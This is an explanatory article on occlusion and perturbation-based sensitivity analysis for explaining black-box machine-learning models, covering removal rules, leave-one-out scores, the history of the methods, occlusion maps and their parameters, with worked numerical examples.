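# Occlusion and Perturbation-Based Sensitivity Analysis of Black-Box Models

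## What does it mean to explain a model by changing its input?

Occlusion and perturbation-based sensitivity analysis are methods for explaining a machine-learning model's output by experiment. An analyst changes part of an input, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. The deliberate change to the input is called a perturbation. An occlusion is a perturbation that covers part of the input with a replacement value, such as a grey square placed over part of a photograph. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 0.9 probability of showing a dog. If the probability drops to 0.2 when a grey square covers the lower left corner, that corner mattered to the prediction. If it stays at 0.9, either the corner mattered little or something elsewhere in the picture compensated for its loss.

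The analyst only needs to choose inputs and observe outputs, so the explanation treats the model as a black box even if its owner knows how it works inside. The same procedure therefore works on a neural network with millions of weights, a collection of decision trees or a commercial model behind a web interface. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, breaks such methods into four steps: sample some data, intervene on it, get the model's predictions for the altered data, and aggregate the results. Most of the difficulty is in the intervention, because a feature can rarely be removed cleanly from an input, and in the aggregation, because there are far more possible interventions than anyone can report.

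### The model and its features

The model is a function f, and its input x = (x₁, …, x_d) has d features. The output f(x) is a single number, such as a predicted price or, for a classifier, the score of one class. A feature is whatever unit the analyst chooses to change or remove, such as a table column, a pixel, an image patch, or a word.

The choice of what to change in the input limits what an explanation can express. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the widely used method LIME, gives the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No list of present and absent image patches can explain such a model, because the tone is in all of them.

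Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as why a bank's model turned down a particular applicant. A global explanation describes which predictors the model relies on across a dataset, such as all the bank's applicants. A predictor can be important locally but not globally. For example, a record of bankruptcy may decide the few cases in which it occurs but still rank low across the whole dataset.

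### The output when some features are missing

Most models cannot run on an incomplete input. A model trained on ten columns needs ten numbers, so "removing" a column means replacing its value with something else. Let S be the set of features the analyst keeps, R the rest, and v(S) the model's output when only the features in S are available. When S includes every feature, v(S) equals f(x). For any smaller set, the analyst needs a rule for filling in R, and most methods use one of three rules.

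- A fixed value: v(S) = f(x_S, b_R). Here b is a baseline chosen in advance, such as zeros, grey pixels or column averages.
- Marginal replacement: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]. The analyst draws values for R from the data without regard to the features that remain, runs the model on each draw and averages the outputs.
- Conditional replacement: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S]. The analyst again averages over draws, but takes only values of R that are likely given the features that remain.

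Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk of death from age, weight and waist measurement, and we want to remove the waist measurement of a very heavy patient. It could be replaced with a fixed value, such as the average waist in the dataset. Marginal replacement runs the model with the waists of patients picked at random, including thin ones. Conditional replacement uses the waists of patients of similar age and weight.

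The three rules sometimes give the same answer. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) proves that marginal and conditional replacement coincide when the features are independent, and that for a linear model, marginal replacement is the same as a fixed baseline at the mean. Real features are rarely independent, and researchers dispute whether the marginal or the conditional rule is right, which a later section discusses. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that split a prediction into one score per feature, concludes that every such method makes assumptions and recommends reporting the rule along with the scores.

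The same notation also applies beyond single predictions. Plotting v(S) against the value of one kept predictor, with marginal replacement applied to all the others, produces a partial dependence curve, a standard global plot, as *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) points out in a comparison of attribution methods.

### The leave-one-out score

The simplest use of v(S) is to remove one feature and subtract. With D for the full set of features, the leave-one-out score of feature i is

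score(i) = v(D) − v(D without i).

A positive score means that the feature raised the output relative to its replacement, and a negative score means that it lowered the output. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, trace the reasoning behind these scores to the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike except for one circumstance and attributes the difference in outcome to that circumstance.

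*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses the model f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, which is small enough to check by hand. Each feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and the input to explain is (1, 1, 1), so the output is 6. Replacing x₃ with its mean lowers the output to 3, so x₃ scores 3. By the same method, x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 2. For a linear model, the leave-one-out score under marginal replacement is the coefficient times the feature's value minus its mean, so a feature at its mean scores zero however large its coefficient.

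Now suppose x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.5 and we use conditional replacement. When x₃ is missing, its expected value given x₂ = 1 is 0.5, so the output falls only to 4.5.

| Feature removed | Output, marginal replacement | Score | Output, conditional replacement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| x₂ | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| x₃ | 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

Both halves of the table use the same model and input, but x₂ scores twice as high as x₁ in one half and the same as x₁ in the other. The marginal scores add up to 6, the whole gap between this prediction and the average one. The conditional scores add up to only 3.5, because x₂ and x₃ carry some of the same information, and removing either one alone does not show the effect of what they share. Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over all orders in which the features could be added, always add up to the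 whole gap but take much more computation.

### Finite changes and gradients

The gradient, which is closely related to leave-one-out scores, is the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes by an infinitesimal amount. Computing it exactly requires access to the model's internals, because software works backwards through the layers and multiplies derivatives. Someone who can only query the model can approximate the gradient by changing a feature very slightly and measuring the change in output. For a decision tree, this approximation is nearly always zero because the output changes only in jumps.

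Besides requiring different access to the model, gradients and leave-one-out scores can rank features in opposite orders. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a linear model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments: C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds far more capital in the second investment. If the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, setting each to zero in turn gives leave-one-out scores of $105,000 and $10,000, so the first accounts for most of the final capital. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures how much the next dollar would add and the leave-one-out score measures how much each existing investment contributes to the total.

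A gradient can also miss an effect entirely. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Neural networks contain many such flat stretches.

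Ancona and colleagues write out an identity that links the two measures. When the replacement value is zero, a leave-one-out score equals the feature's value times the average gradient as the feature goes from zero to that value. In the flat-topped function, the gradient is 1 over the first half of this range and 0 over the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying it by the feature's value, 2, gives the correct change of 1.

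The advantage of gradients is speed. One backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel, while occlusion needs a new run of the model for every feature or patch. When Ancona and colleagues wrote, some perturbation methods took hours on a single image.

### Three choices behind every method

Covert and colleagues showed that 26 of the dozens of explanation methods published by 2020 work by removing features and observing how the model responds. The methods had looked unrelated, but they differ in only three choices.

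The fill-in rule inside v(S) specifies how the method removes features. Besides the three rules above, some methods blur an image region, fill it in with a generative model, or train a separate model for each set of features.

The definition of v(S) above uses the model's prediction. An analyst can instead measure the loss, which is the size of the model's error against the true answer, either for one input or averaged over a dataset. The choice changes what a score means. For example, removing a feature that pushes a prediction strongly in the wrong direction changes the prediction a lot and reduces the loss.

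Perturbation methods differ in how they summarise the results. A model with 20 features has more than a million possible sets S of kept features, which give too many outputs for a person to read. Leaving out one feature at a time needs only 20 of those sets besides the full one. Other methods add each feature alone to an empty input, average over many sets, fit a simple model to the outputs, or search for a small set that determines the prediction.

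Four of the best-known methods fit the scheme as follows.

| Method | Removal | Behaviour | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Fixed value, such as a grey or black patch | One prediction | Leave-one-out score |
| LIME, for images | Fixed value, greyed-out patches | One prediction | Coefficients of a linear model fitted to many masked copies |
| SHAP | Conditional in its definition, marginal in its usual software | One prediction | Shapley value |
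| Permutation test | Marginal, by shuffling one column of the dataset | Average loss over the dataset | Leave-one-out score |

Occlusion and the permutation test are closely related. Occlusion produces heatmaps of single photographs and the permutation test ranks the columns of a table, but both remove one part of the input at a time and measure the difference in the result. Because the three choices are independent, an analyst can also recombine them, and Covert and colleagues built and compared more than 60 new methods this way.

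The scheme also helps diagnose why explanations disagree. In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) restate it in terms of mathematical operators and argue that two single-feature explanations of the same behaviour can differ only in the removal rule or the summary. Their example includes a model with the term 3x₁x₂, where x₂ is +1 or −1 with equal probability and x₁ averages zero. Take an input with x₁ = x₂ = 1. Adding x₁ alone to an empty input doesn't change the output, because the term averages to zero over the unknown x₂, so someone shown only this result would call x₁ irrelevant. But removing x₁ from the full input lowers the output by 3.

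### Explaining the model and explaining the world

All of these scores describe f, whether or not f has learned anything true, so a correct explanation of a bad model can look absurd.

Ribeiro and colleagues built such a model on purpose. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like. For a husky in the snow that was misclassified as a wolf, LIME highlighted the snow. This explanation describes the classifier correctly, even though snow is a bad way to tell a wolf from a husky. A map that highlighted the animal's muzzle would have looked more sensible but been false. This kind of correctness is called faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation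 matches how the model behaves, whether or not it looks plausible to a person.

The researchers showed the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow or background as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The group was small, and answering the same questions twice about the same pictures may have led some students to reconsider even without the explanations. Still, it was useful to find the model's mistake, which an explanation altered to look more sensible would have hidden.

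Some people explain a model to learn about the world. Chen and colleagues contrast a rejected loan applicant, who needs to know what the bank's particular model responds to, with a cancer researcher who trains a model on gene activity to learn which genes affect the response to a drug. The researcher has no interest in that particular model and would readily use another. But *Methods Overview* warns that models that predict about equally well can yield different interpretations, so a faithful explanation of one model may reveal little about the genes.

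Changing an input shows its effect on the model's output, which can differ from its effect in the world. Lowering the blood-pressure entry in a patient's record and running the model again shows exactly how the model's risk estimate responds to that entry. It does not show what would happen to the patient on a drug that lowers blood pressure, because the drug may change other things too, and the model may have used blood pressure only as a sign of some other illness. Sarpong and Commey say that confusing these two effects is a major source of misreading in high-stakes fields.

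## Where did these methods come from?

Ecologists were among the first to study trained neural networks by changing their inputs. In the 1990s they began using small networks to predict things such as fish diversity in rivers, algal growth and trout abundance. The networks often predicted better than classical models, but they had nothing as easy to interpret as a regression model's coefficient for each variable. Lek and Guégan (1999), in *Artificial neural networks as a tool in ecological modelling, an introduction*, called the network a "black box" approach and praised its predictive power. Within a few years, the phrase had become a complaint. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, reported that critics believed networks gave little insight into what each variable contributed, and that a review the year before had compared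 eight methods for determining those contributions.

### Varying one input at a time

In 1996 Sovan Lek, an ecologist in Toulouse, and several colleagues described what came to be called Lek's profile method. The analyst picks one input to a neural network, such as stream depth, and holds every other input at its minimum in the dataset. The analyst then raises depth in steps from its lowest value to its highest, runs the network at each step, and plots the output. The analyst repeats this with the other inputs held at higher levels, such as their 20th percentile, up to their maximum, producing one curve per level for each input. Twelve steps and five levels would take 60 runs per input. The method doesn't require access to the network's weights, and *Conduct a sensitivity analysis of model responses in a neural network*, the manual page of a later software version, points out that it extends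 to any model that can make predictions.

The curves show whether predicted trout numbers rise with depth, level off or peak somewhere in the middle. If the curves have different shapes at different levels, the effect of depth depends on the other inputs.

Franceschini and colleagues (2019) sort the main sensitivity analyses that ecologists use on neural networks into four families: profile, perturbation, partial-derivative and weight methods. Perturbation methods change one input and hold the others fixed. In the version that Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2022) describe in *NeuralSens*, the analyst adds random noise to the input and records how much the network's error changes. Partial-derivative methods compute gradients. Weight methods, which go back to work by Garson in 1991, add up the connection strengths that lead from an input to the output, so they don't treat the network as a black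 box.

A profile does little to help a fisheries manager understand why the network predicts few trout in a particular stream. Its curves describe artificial streams in which the other inputs are all at their minimum or all at their maximum, and probably no real stream is like that. Pizarroso and colleagues note that the method can therefore test the network in situations that the training data do not contain. A later modification groups similar records and holds the other inputs at the centre of each group, which avoids the most unlikely combinations but makes the result depend on the grouping.

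Even with realistic settings, a curve shows how the output would change if the depth changed, but the manager wants to know how much this stream's actual depth contributed to this prediction. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) similarly argues that gradients explain a change in the prediction rather than the prediction itself. The manager could get a curve for this stream alone by holding the other inputs at the stream's values, but would still have to decide which other depths to compare with the actual depth.

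Several better-known methods, like those of the ecologists, describe how a model behaves over a whole dataset. They include Breiman's permutation importance and Friedman's partial dependence, both from 2001, and the later sensitivity analysis of Cortez and Embrechts.

### A score for a single prediction

Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko, computer scientists at the University of Ljubljana, set out to explain one prediction at a time in *Explaining Classifications for Individual Instances* (2008). Their method works with any classifier that outputs probabilities. A case x has attributes A₁, …, A_d, which is their word for features, and the score of an attribute is the prediction difference:

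predDiff_i(x) = f(x) − f(x without A_i)

This is a leave-one-out score, and as usual the difficulty is in the second term. Some classifiers accept a blank. Naive Bayes, for example, can simply skip a missing attribute. Others handle blanks in ways of their own, so the difference could reflect the handling of the blank more than the importance of the attribute. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko instead asked what the model would output on average if nobody knew the value of A_i. For a class y, with a_s running over the possible values of A_i, that is

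p(y | x without A_i) = Σ_s p(A_i = a_s | x without A_i) · p(y | x with A_i = a_s)

The second factor is easy to get: put the value a_s into the case and run the model. The first factor, the probability of each value given the rest of the case, is hard to estimate because few training cases match x on all the other attributes. So they replaced it with the prior probability of the value, meaning its share of the training data:

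p(y | x without A_i) ≈ Σ_s p(A_i = a_s) · p(y | x with A_i = a_s)

The exact formula is conditional replacement and the approximation is marginal replacement.

Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant a 0.8 probability of repaying if she owns her home, 0.5 if she rents and 0.4 if she lives with relatives, with everything else about her unchanged. If 60% of past applicants owned, 30% rented and 10% lived with relatives, the weighted average probability is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.67. Owning her home would then score 0.8 − 0.67 = +0.13, and renting would score 0.5 − 0.67 = −0.17.

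These scores depend on who else is in the data. If 98% of past applicants owned their homes, the average would be almost 0.8 and owning a home would score almost zero, even though the model had not changed. The score measures how much it matters that she has this value rather than a typical one.

A numeric attribute such as income has too many values to list, so the analyst divides its range into intervals and uses one representative value from each. The method needs few runs of the model. Ten attributes with five values each take 41 runs, one for the original case and four for each attribute.

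### Probability, information and weight of evidence

The subtraction can take place on three scales. The simplest is the difference in probability. The second is the difference in information, log₂ p(y | x) − log₂ p(y | x without A_i). The third is the weight of evidence, a quantity that the statistician I. J. Good wrote about in 1950. It uses the odds, p / (1 − p), in place of the probability:

WE_i = log₂ odds(y | x) − log₂ odds(y | x without A_i)

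Both logarithmic scales are in bits, and one bit of weight of evidence means that the attribute doubled the odds. The choice of scale can reverse a ranking, as two made-up attributes show.

| Probability with the attribute | Probability without it | Difference in probability | Difference in information | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.14 bits | 3.46 bits |
| 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.26 bits | 0.52 bits |

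The two attributes score equally on the first scale. The second attribute scores higher on information, because 0.54 is a larger multiple of 0.45 than 0.99 is of 0.90. The first scores much higher on weight of evidence, because it cuts the chance of being wrong from one in ten to one in a hundred. With two classes, weight of evidence is also symmetric, unlike information. Evidence of 3.46 bits for "yes" is evidence of −3.46 bits for "no".

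Weight of evidence has no finite value when the model is certain, because a probability of 1 has infinite odds. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko therefore applied the Laplace correction, which adds one imaginary example of each class to the count. With N training examples and two classes, a probability p becomes (pN + 1) / (N + 2).

### A worked example

Their small example has four attributes, each 0 or 1, and a class given by C = A₁ AND (A₂ equals A₃). A₄ does not affect the class. Assume the model has learned this rule perfectly and that 0 and 1 are equally common. The instance to explain is x = (1, 0, 0, 1), for which the model gives class 1 a probability of 1.

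The model outputs 1 when A₁ = 1 and 0 when A₁ = 0. Removing A₁ means averaging these outputs, which gives 0.5, so the difference in probability is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With N = 16, one example for each combination of four binary attributes, the correction changes 1 to 17/18 (odds of 17) and leaves 0.5 unchanged (odds of 1). The weight of evidence is therefore log₂ 17, or about 4.09 bits.

Removing A₂ has the same effect, because A₂ = 1 would no longer match A₃, and the same goes for A₃. Changing A₄ never alters the output, so it scores 0.

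| Attribute removed | Probability of class 1 afterwards | Difference in probability | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.09 bits |
| A₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.09 bits |
| A₃ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.09 bits |
| A₄ | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |

These scores apply only to this case. For (0, 0, 0, 1), the model gives class 1 a probability of 0. A₁ then scores −4.09 bits, and A₂ and A₃ score 0 because changing either one can't produce class 1 while A₁ is 0.

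Lek's profile method would mislead someone trying to understand x. With every other attribute at its minimum, the curve for A₂ stays at 0, because A₁ is 0. With every other attribute at its maximum, the curve rises from 0 to 1, because A₃ is 1. Both curves suggest that raising A₂ never lowers the output. But in x, where A₁ is 1 and A₃ is 0, raising A₂ from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Neither curve covers that combination of A₁ and A₃.

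Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko reported that their explanations closely followed the models they tested. But scores from removing one attribute at a time fail when two attributes are redundant. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2008) set out to fix this in *Towards a Model Independent Method for Explaining Classification for Individual Instances*. They also called the earlier method a rare example of an explanation method that works with any model.

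### Two models of one passenger

Because the method needs only outputs, it can compare models with different internal structures. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko trained several classifiers on data about the Titanic's passengers and crew to predict survival from sex, age group and ticket class. For the same first-class adult man, naive Bayes gave a survival chance of 50% and a support vector machine gave 22%, and the explanations showed that his sex, age group and ticket class affected the two predictions differently.

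Naive Bayes treats each attribute as a separate piece of evidence that multiplies the odds, so anyone can follow the calculation from the passenger counts. Of 2,201 people aboard, 711 survived and 1,490 died. Holding a first-class ticket multiplies these starting odds by about 3.5, a weight of evidence of +1.80 bits. Being male multiplies them by 0.56 (−0.83 bits) and being an adult by 0.95 (−0.07 bits). For a man in first class, the ticket roughly offsets his sex and the low starting odds, giving him a 47% chance of survival, close to the trained model's 50%.

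The support vector machine's 22% is close to the 21% survival rate of all males aboard. One would expect such a figure from a model that relies mainly on sex and gives little weight to a man's ticket.

Of the 175 first-class men, 57 (33%) survived, so one model's estimate was too high and the other's too low. Naive Bayes gave a first-class ticket too much weight for men because most first-class survivors were women. The two percentages show that the estimates differ, and the scores give readers a reason to check how ticket class and sex combine.

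### A similar method for customer scores

Lemaire, Féraud and Voisine were also working on this problem, in customer relations. In June 2008 they presented *Contact personalization using a score understanding method* at a neural-network conference in Hong Kong. In their setting, a company's model scores each customer, for example on how likely they are to buy something, and an employee about to contact a customer wants to know why that customer got their score.

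Like the Ljubljana method, the method of Lemaire and colleagues explains individual cases and works with any model that produces a score. It measures separately how important a variable is for a given customer and how important the variable's particular value is, whereas the prediction difference combines the two in a single signed number. The separation is useful to a salesperson, who may see that contract type matters a great deal to a customer's score and then need to know whether this customer's contract raises or lowers it. *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction* (Robnik-Šikonja, 2018), an overview of perturbation methods, lists the paper by Lemaire and colleagues in its references and calls Robnik-Šikonja's own 2008 method EXPLAIN.

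### Mill and the psychology of "if only"

The reasoning behind these methods is much older than the models. It is Mill's method of difference, one of his five methods for inferring causes, which compares two cases that differ in only one respect. The method is hard to apply outside a computer because such pairs are rare in nature. Two streams that differ in depth, for example, will usually differ in temperature and current too. With a computer model, an analyst can create as many pairs as they want by changing one part of the input and keeping the rest exactly the same.

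In everyday reasoning, people sometimes imagine that something had not happened and ask whether things would have turned out differently. Psychologists call this a subtractive counterfactual. For example, someone might think that a driver would have got home safely if he had not taken that road. Covert and colleagues argue that every removal-based explanation works this way, though its inventors usually did not have psychology in mind.

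Removing a person's age from a situation is harder than removing a decision to take a certain road, because everyone has some age. For attributes like age, Covert and colleagues turn to norm theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed in 1986. According to this theory, people judge what is normal by recalling and imagining versions of a situation in which some aspects stay fixed and others vary. Averaging a model's output over the possible values of one attribute, with the rest of the case fixed, is a numerical counterpart to this process.

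The theory does not determine which imagined versions should count most. On this question, Covert and colleagues cite a study in which Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1982) asked people to imagine undoing a bad outcome. People preferred changes that made the story less surprising. If a man had died in a crash on an unusual route home, they tended to imagine him taking his usual route. Kahneman and Tversky called this the downhill rule. Covert and colleagues take it as some support for conditional replacement, which gives more weight to values that fit the rest of the case. By that standard, the exact formula of 2008 is closer to how people tend to imagine alternatives than the approximation with prior probabilities. The support is weak, though, because the rule describes which explanations come naturally to people, not which ones are faithful to a model. Covert and colleagues also call their review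 of the psychology far from comprehensive.

*Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), a shorter version of the same work, calls it remarkable that so many researchers arrived at the principle "with some degree of independence". Some of the methods, however, clearly build on earlier ones. Štrumbelj and Kononenko started from the 2008 method, and so did Zintgraf and colleagues, who adapted it to images in 2017, as *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) records. Computer vision researchers often start the history with later work. *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (2022) counts the occlusion maps of Zeiler and Fergus, published in 2014, among the earliest perturbation-based explanations, although Lek's profiles are 18 years older.

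Covert and colleagues suspect that psychology may explain why the idea keeps returning. Another, more ordinary explanation is that someone who can only query a model can change only its inputs. But that doesn't explain why they would remove a feature and take the difference. Lek and his colleagues could have done this with their networks, but they drew curves instead.

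## How is an occlusion map made, and what does it show?

An occlusion map is a leave-one-out analysis of an image. Removing a single pixel rarely changes a classifier's output much, so the analyst covers a square of pixels instead, moves the square across the image, and draws the resulting scores as a heatmap.

### The procedure

1. Run the model on the intact image x and note f(x), the score of one class. This is usually the class the model ranks first, but any class will do.
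2. Choose a patch size, a replacement value such as mid-grey, and a stride, which is the number of pixels the patch moves between runs.
3. Put the patch in the top left corner, run the model again and record the drop, Δ₁ = f(x) − f(x with patch 1 covered).
4. Move the patch one stride to the right and repeat. At the end of the row, move down one stride and start again from the left, until the patch has crossed the whole image.
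5. Give each pixel the average drop of all the patches that covered it.
6. Colour the image by these averages.

As with any leave-one-out score, a negative value marks a region that counted against the class.

With a 32-pixel patch and a stride of 8, the patch covers most pixels at 16 positions but a corner pixel at only one, so the map is less reliable near the edges. Some versions skip the averaging and plot one value per patch position. The meaning of the colours also varies. The occlusion tool in MONAI, an open-source toolkit for medical imaging, maps the probability that remains after occlusion instead of the drop in probability, so the lowest values mark the most important regions.

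The time needed to make an occlusion map depends on the number of patch positions, because the model runs once for each. An image W pixels wide has (W − p)/s + 1 positions in each row for a patch p pixels wide and a stride of s, and a square image has the same number of rows. For a 224-pixel image and a 32-pixel patch, a stride of 8 gives 25 × 25 = 625 queries and a stride of 2 gives 97 × 97 = 9,409. If each query takes 10 milliseconds, the map takes about 6 seconds at the larger stride and a minute and a half at the smaller one. Analysts often use a coarser grid. *Explainable ensemble transfer learning for skin lesion classification with multi-method explainability validation* (2026) uses a 28-pixel grey patch and a stride of 14, which takes 225 queries per image. Each query returns a score for every class, so one set of queries is enough to map them all.

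### The dog, the ball and the car

The method became well known through Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), the preprint of their 2014 paper. They wanted to know whether an image classifier locates the object in a photograph or just uses the surrounding scene, such as the water around a boat. They trained an eight-layer network on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, then slid a grey square over test photographs. At each position they recorded the probability of the correct class and the network's top-ranked label.

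Zeiler and Fergus also looked inside the network, which goes beyond black-box analysis. The network's fifth layer contains 256 feature maps, each a small grid of numbers that shows how strongly one learned pattern is present in each part of the image. For each photograph, they picked the feature map with the strongest response and measured how its total activity changed as the square moved.

One photograph shows a pomeranian, a small dog, with a tennis ball. For most positions of the square, the network's first choice was still "pomeranian". When the square covered the dog's face but not the ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and the first choice became "tennis ball".

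In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map responded to text on the car, but the probability of the correct class was most sensitive to covering the wheel. Someone who had looked only at that feature map would have concluded that the network recognised the car by its lettering. In a third photograph, which contains several objects, the strongest feature map responded to faces, while the classification depended on the dog. Zeiler and Fergus explain that the classifier uses many feature maps.

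Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network locates objects, because the probability of the correct class fell significantly when the square covered the object. The maps support this for the three photographs shown, but three are too few to establish how often the network relies on the background instead. The result may also differ for another network, such as the husky classifier that relied on snow, which would have failed the same test.

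The experiment also tested a separate technique that Zeiler and Fergus had developed, which works backwards through the network's layers to picture what each feature map responds to. When the grey square covered the structure shown in one of these pictures, the feature map's activity dropped, which was evidence that the picture was right. Researchers still often use occlusion to check explanations that come from inside a network.

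### Do eyes count as eyes?

Zeiler and Fergus also used occlusion to test whether the network had learned that dogs' faces have corresponding parts. Nobody had programmed it to match one dog's left eye with another's. If it had learned to, hiding the left eye should change its internal representation in a similar way for every dog.

They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and masked the same part of the face in each. For photograph i and layer l, they subtracted the layer's list of numbers after masking from the list before masking:

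εᵢ = xᵢ − x̃ᵢ

They kept only the sign of each entry, which shows whether masking lowered or raised that number. Then they compared the photographs in pairs and counted the entries whose signs differed (the Hamming distance). A low count means masking had a consistent effect across the dogs. They repeated the test for the right eye, the nose and random parts of the dog.

| Masked part | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
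|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

At layer 5, the eyes and nose score lower than random parts, which Zeiler and Fergus take as a sign of some correspondence. At layer 7, the scores are nearly equal, which they suggest may be because the upper layers distinguish between breeds.

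Five photographs make only ten pairs, and each photograph belongs to four of them, so one unusual dog could shift the averages a lot. Even at layer 5, the ranges for the nose and for random parts overlap slightly.

The test also doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. Layer 5 keeps a rough spatial layout of the image, a 6 × 6 grid. The left eye is in roughly the same place in all five portraits taken from the front, so masking it disturbs roughly the same cells, whether or not the network has learned anything about eyes. If the random patches fell in different places in different photographs, they would disturb different cells and score higher for that reason alone. This would also explain why the gap disappears at layer 7, which has no spatial layout. Masking the same position in each photograph, regardless of what was there, would have been a better comparison.

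### Patch size and stride

The patch size limits how precisely a map can locate important pixels. If a model's output depends on a single pixel, then with a 32-pixel patch and a stride of 1, every patch that covers this pixel produces the same drop. A pixel 16 pixels to the right shares half of those patches, so it gets half the score. The map therefore shows a blurred spot 63 pixels wide. Reducing the stride doesn't remove the blur, because the patch size causes it.

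Small patches have a worse problem than large ones, because a classifier that has lost a few pixels of a dog's ear can still use the rest of the ear. Ancona and colleagues occluded the same photograph with grey squares of different sizes, and the map focused on the main subject only when the squares were large. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) describe the same trade-off in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a review of methods for explaining models that analyse tissue slides. Large masks may remove several features at once, while small ones can amplify noise and make the estimates unstable. They advise testing several sizes. A region that stands out at every size is a more reliable finding than one that stands out at a single size.

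A large stride saves queries but can miss features the model relies on. Suppose the stride equals the patch size, so that the patches tile the image without overlapping, and a face is exactly the size of one patch. If the face is centred on the corner where four patches meet, each of them covers only a quarter of it. A classifier that can recognise a face from the remaining three quarters would show almost no drop in score for any patch. With a stride of half the patch size, one patch would cover the whole face in this example, but the map would need about four times as many queries.

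*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) found that the colour of the patch (the replacement value) also changes the result, partly because convolutional networks are very sensitive to edges and a plain square adds some.

### Probability or raw score?

The analyst also has to decide which output to record. Most classifiers first compute a raw score z for each class, and then turn the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

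p(class c) = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The sum in the denominator runs over all classes, so the probability of one class depends on the scores of all the others. That probability can fall because the evidence for the class is gone or because another class's score has risen.

In a made-up case with two classes, dog and ball, the raw scores for the intact image are 4 and 2, which give "dog" a probability of 0.88.

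| Region covered | Dog score | Ball score | Dog probability | Drop in dog probability | Drop in dog score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 0.88 | – | – |
| A | 4 | 5 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 0.88 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 2 |

A map of probabilities shows A as the most important region and B as irrelevant, while a map of raw scores shows the reverse. Covering A doesn't change the dog's score, and the dog's probability falls only because the ball's score rises. This may happen when A contains something that lowers the ball's score.

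Both maps are valid, but the probability map helps explain why the model chose "dog" over the alternatives, while the raw-score map helps explain what raised the dog score. The weakness of raw scores is that they can change without affecting the model's decision. Adding the same number to every class's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, as with B's drop of 3 in both scores. A good compromise is to record the gap between the two scores, which shrinks by 3 for A, 0 for B and 2 for C. With two classes, this gap is the logarithm of the odds, so the change in it is the weight of evidence that Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko used, apart from the base of the logarithm. The gap can be computed from the probabilities alone, because log(p_dog / p_ball) = z_dog − z_ball.

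Probabilities also barely change when the model is very confident, even if the scores change a lot. If the score is 10 for "dog" and 2 for the only other class, "dog" has a probability of 0.9997. Covering a region that reduces the dog score to 7 lowers the probability only to 0.993, so an important region looks unimportant on the map.

The pomeranian map shows probabilities, so we can't tell from it alone whether hiding the face removed evidence for a dog or raised the score for a ball. "Tennis ball" became the first choice, but that could have happened with its score unchanged. Recording the raw scores of both classes would have shown how each one changed. MONAI's tool applies softmax by default but lets the user turn it off.

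### Comparison with gradient times input

A much faster method, gradient times input, multiplies each pixel's value by the gradient of the output with respect to that pixel. For a linear model, it gives exactly the same scores as occlusion with zeros. Take

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d

Setting xᵢ to zero removes one term from the sum, so the occlusion score is

f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = 0) = wᵢxᵢ

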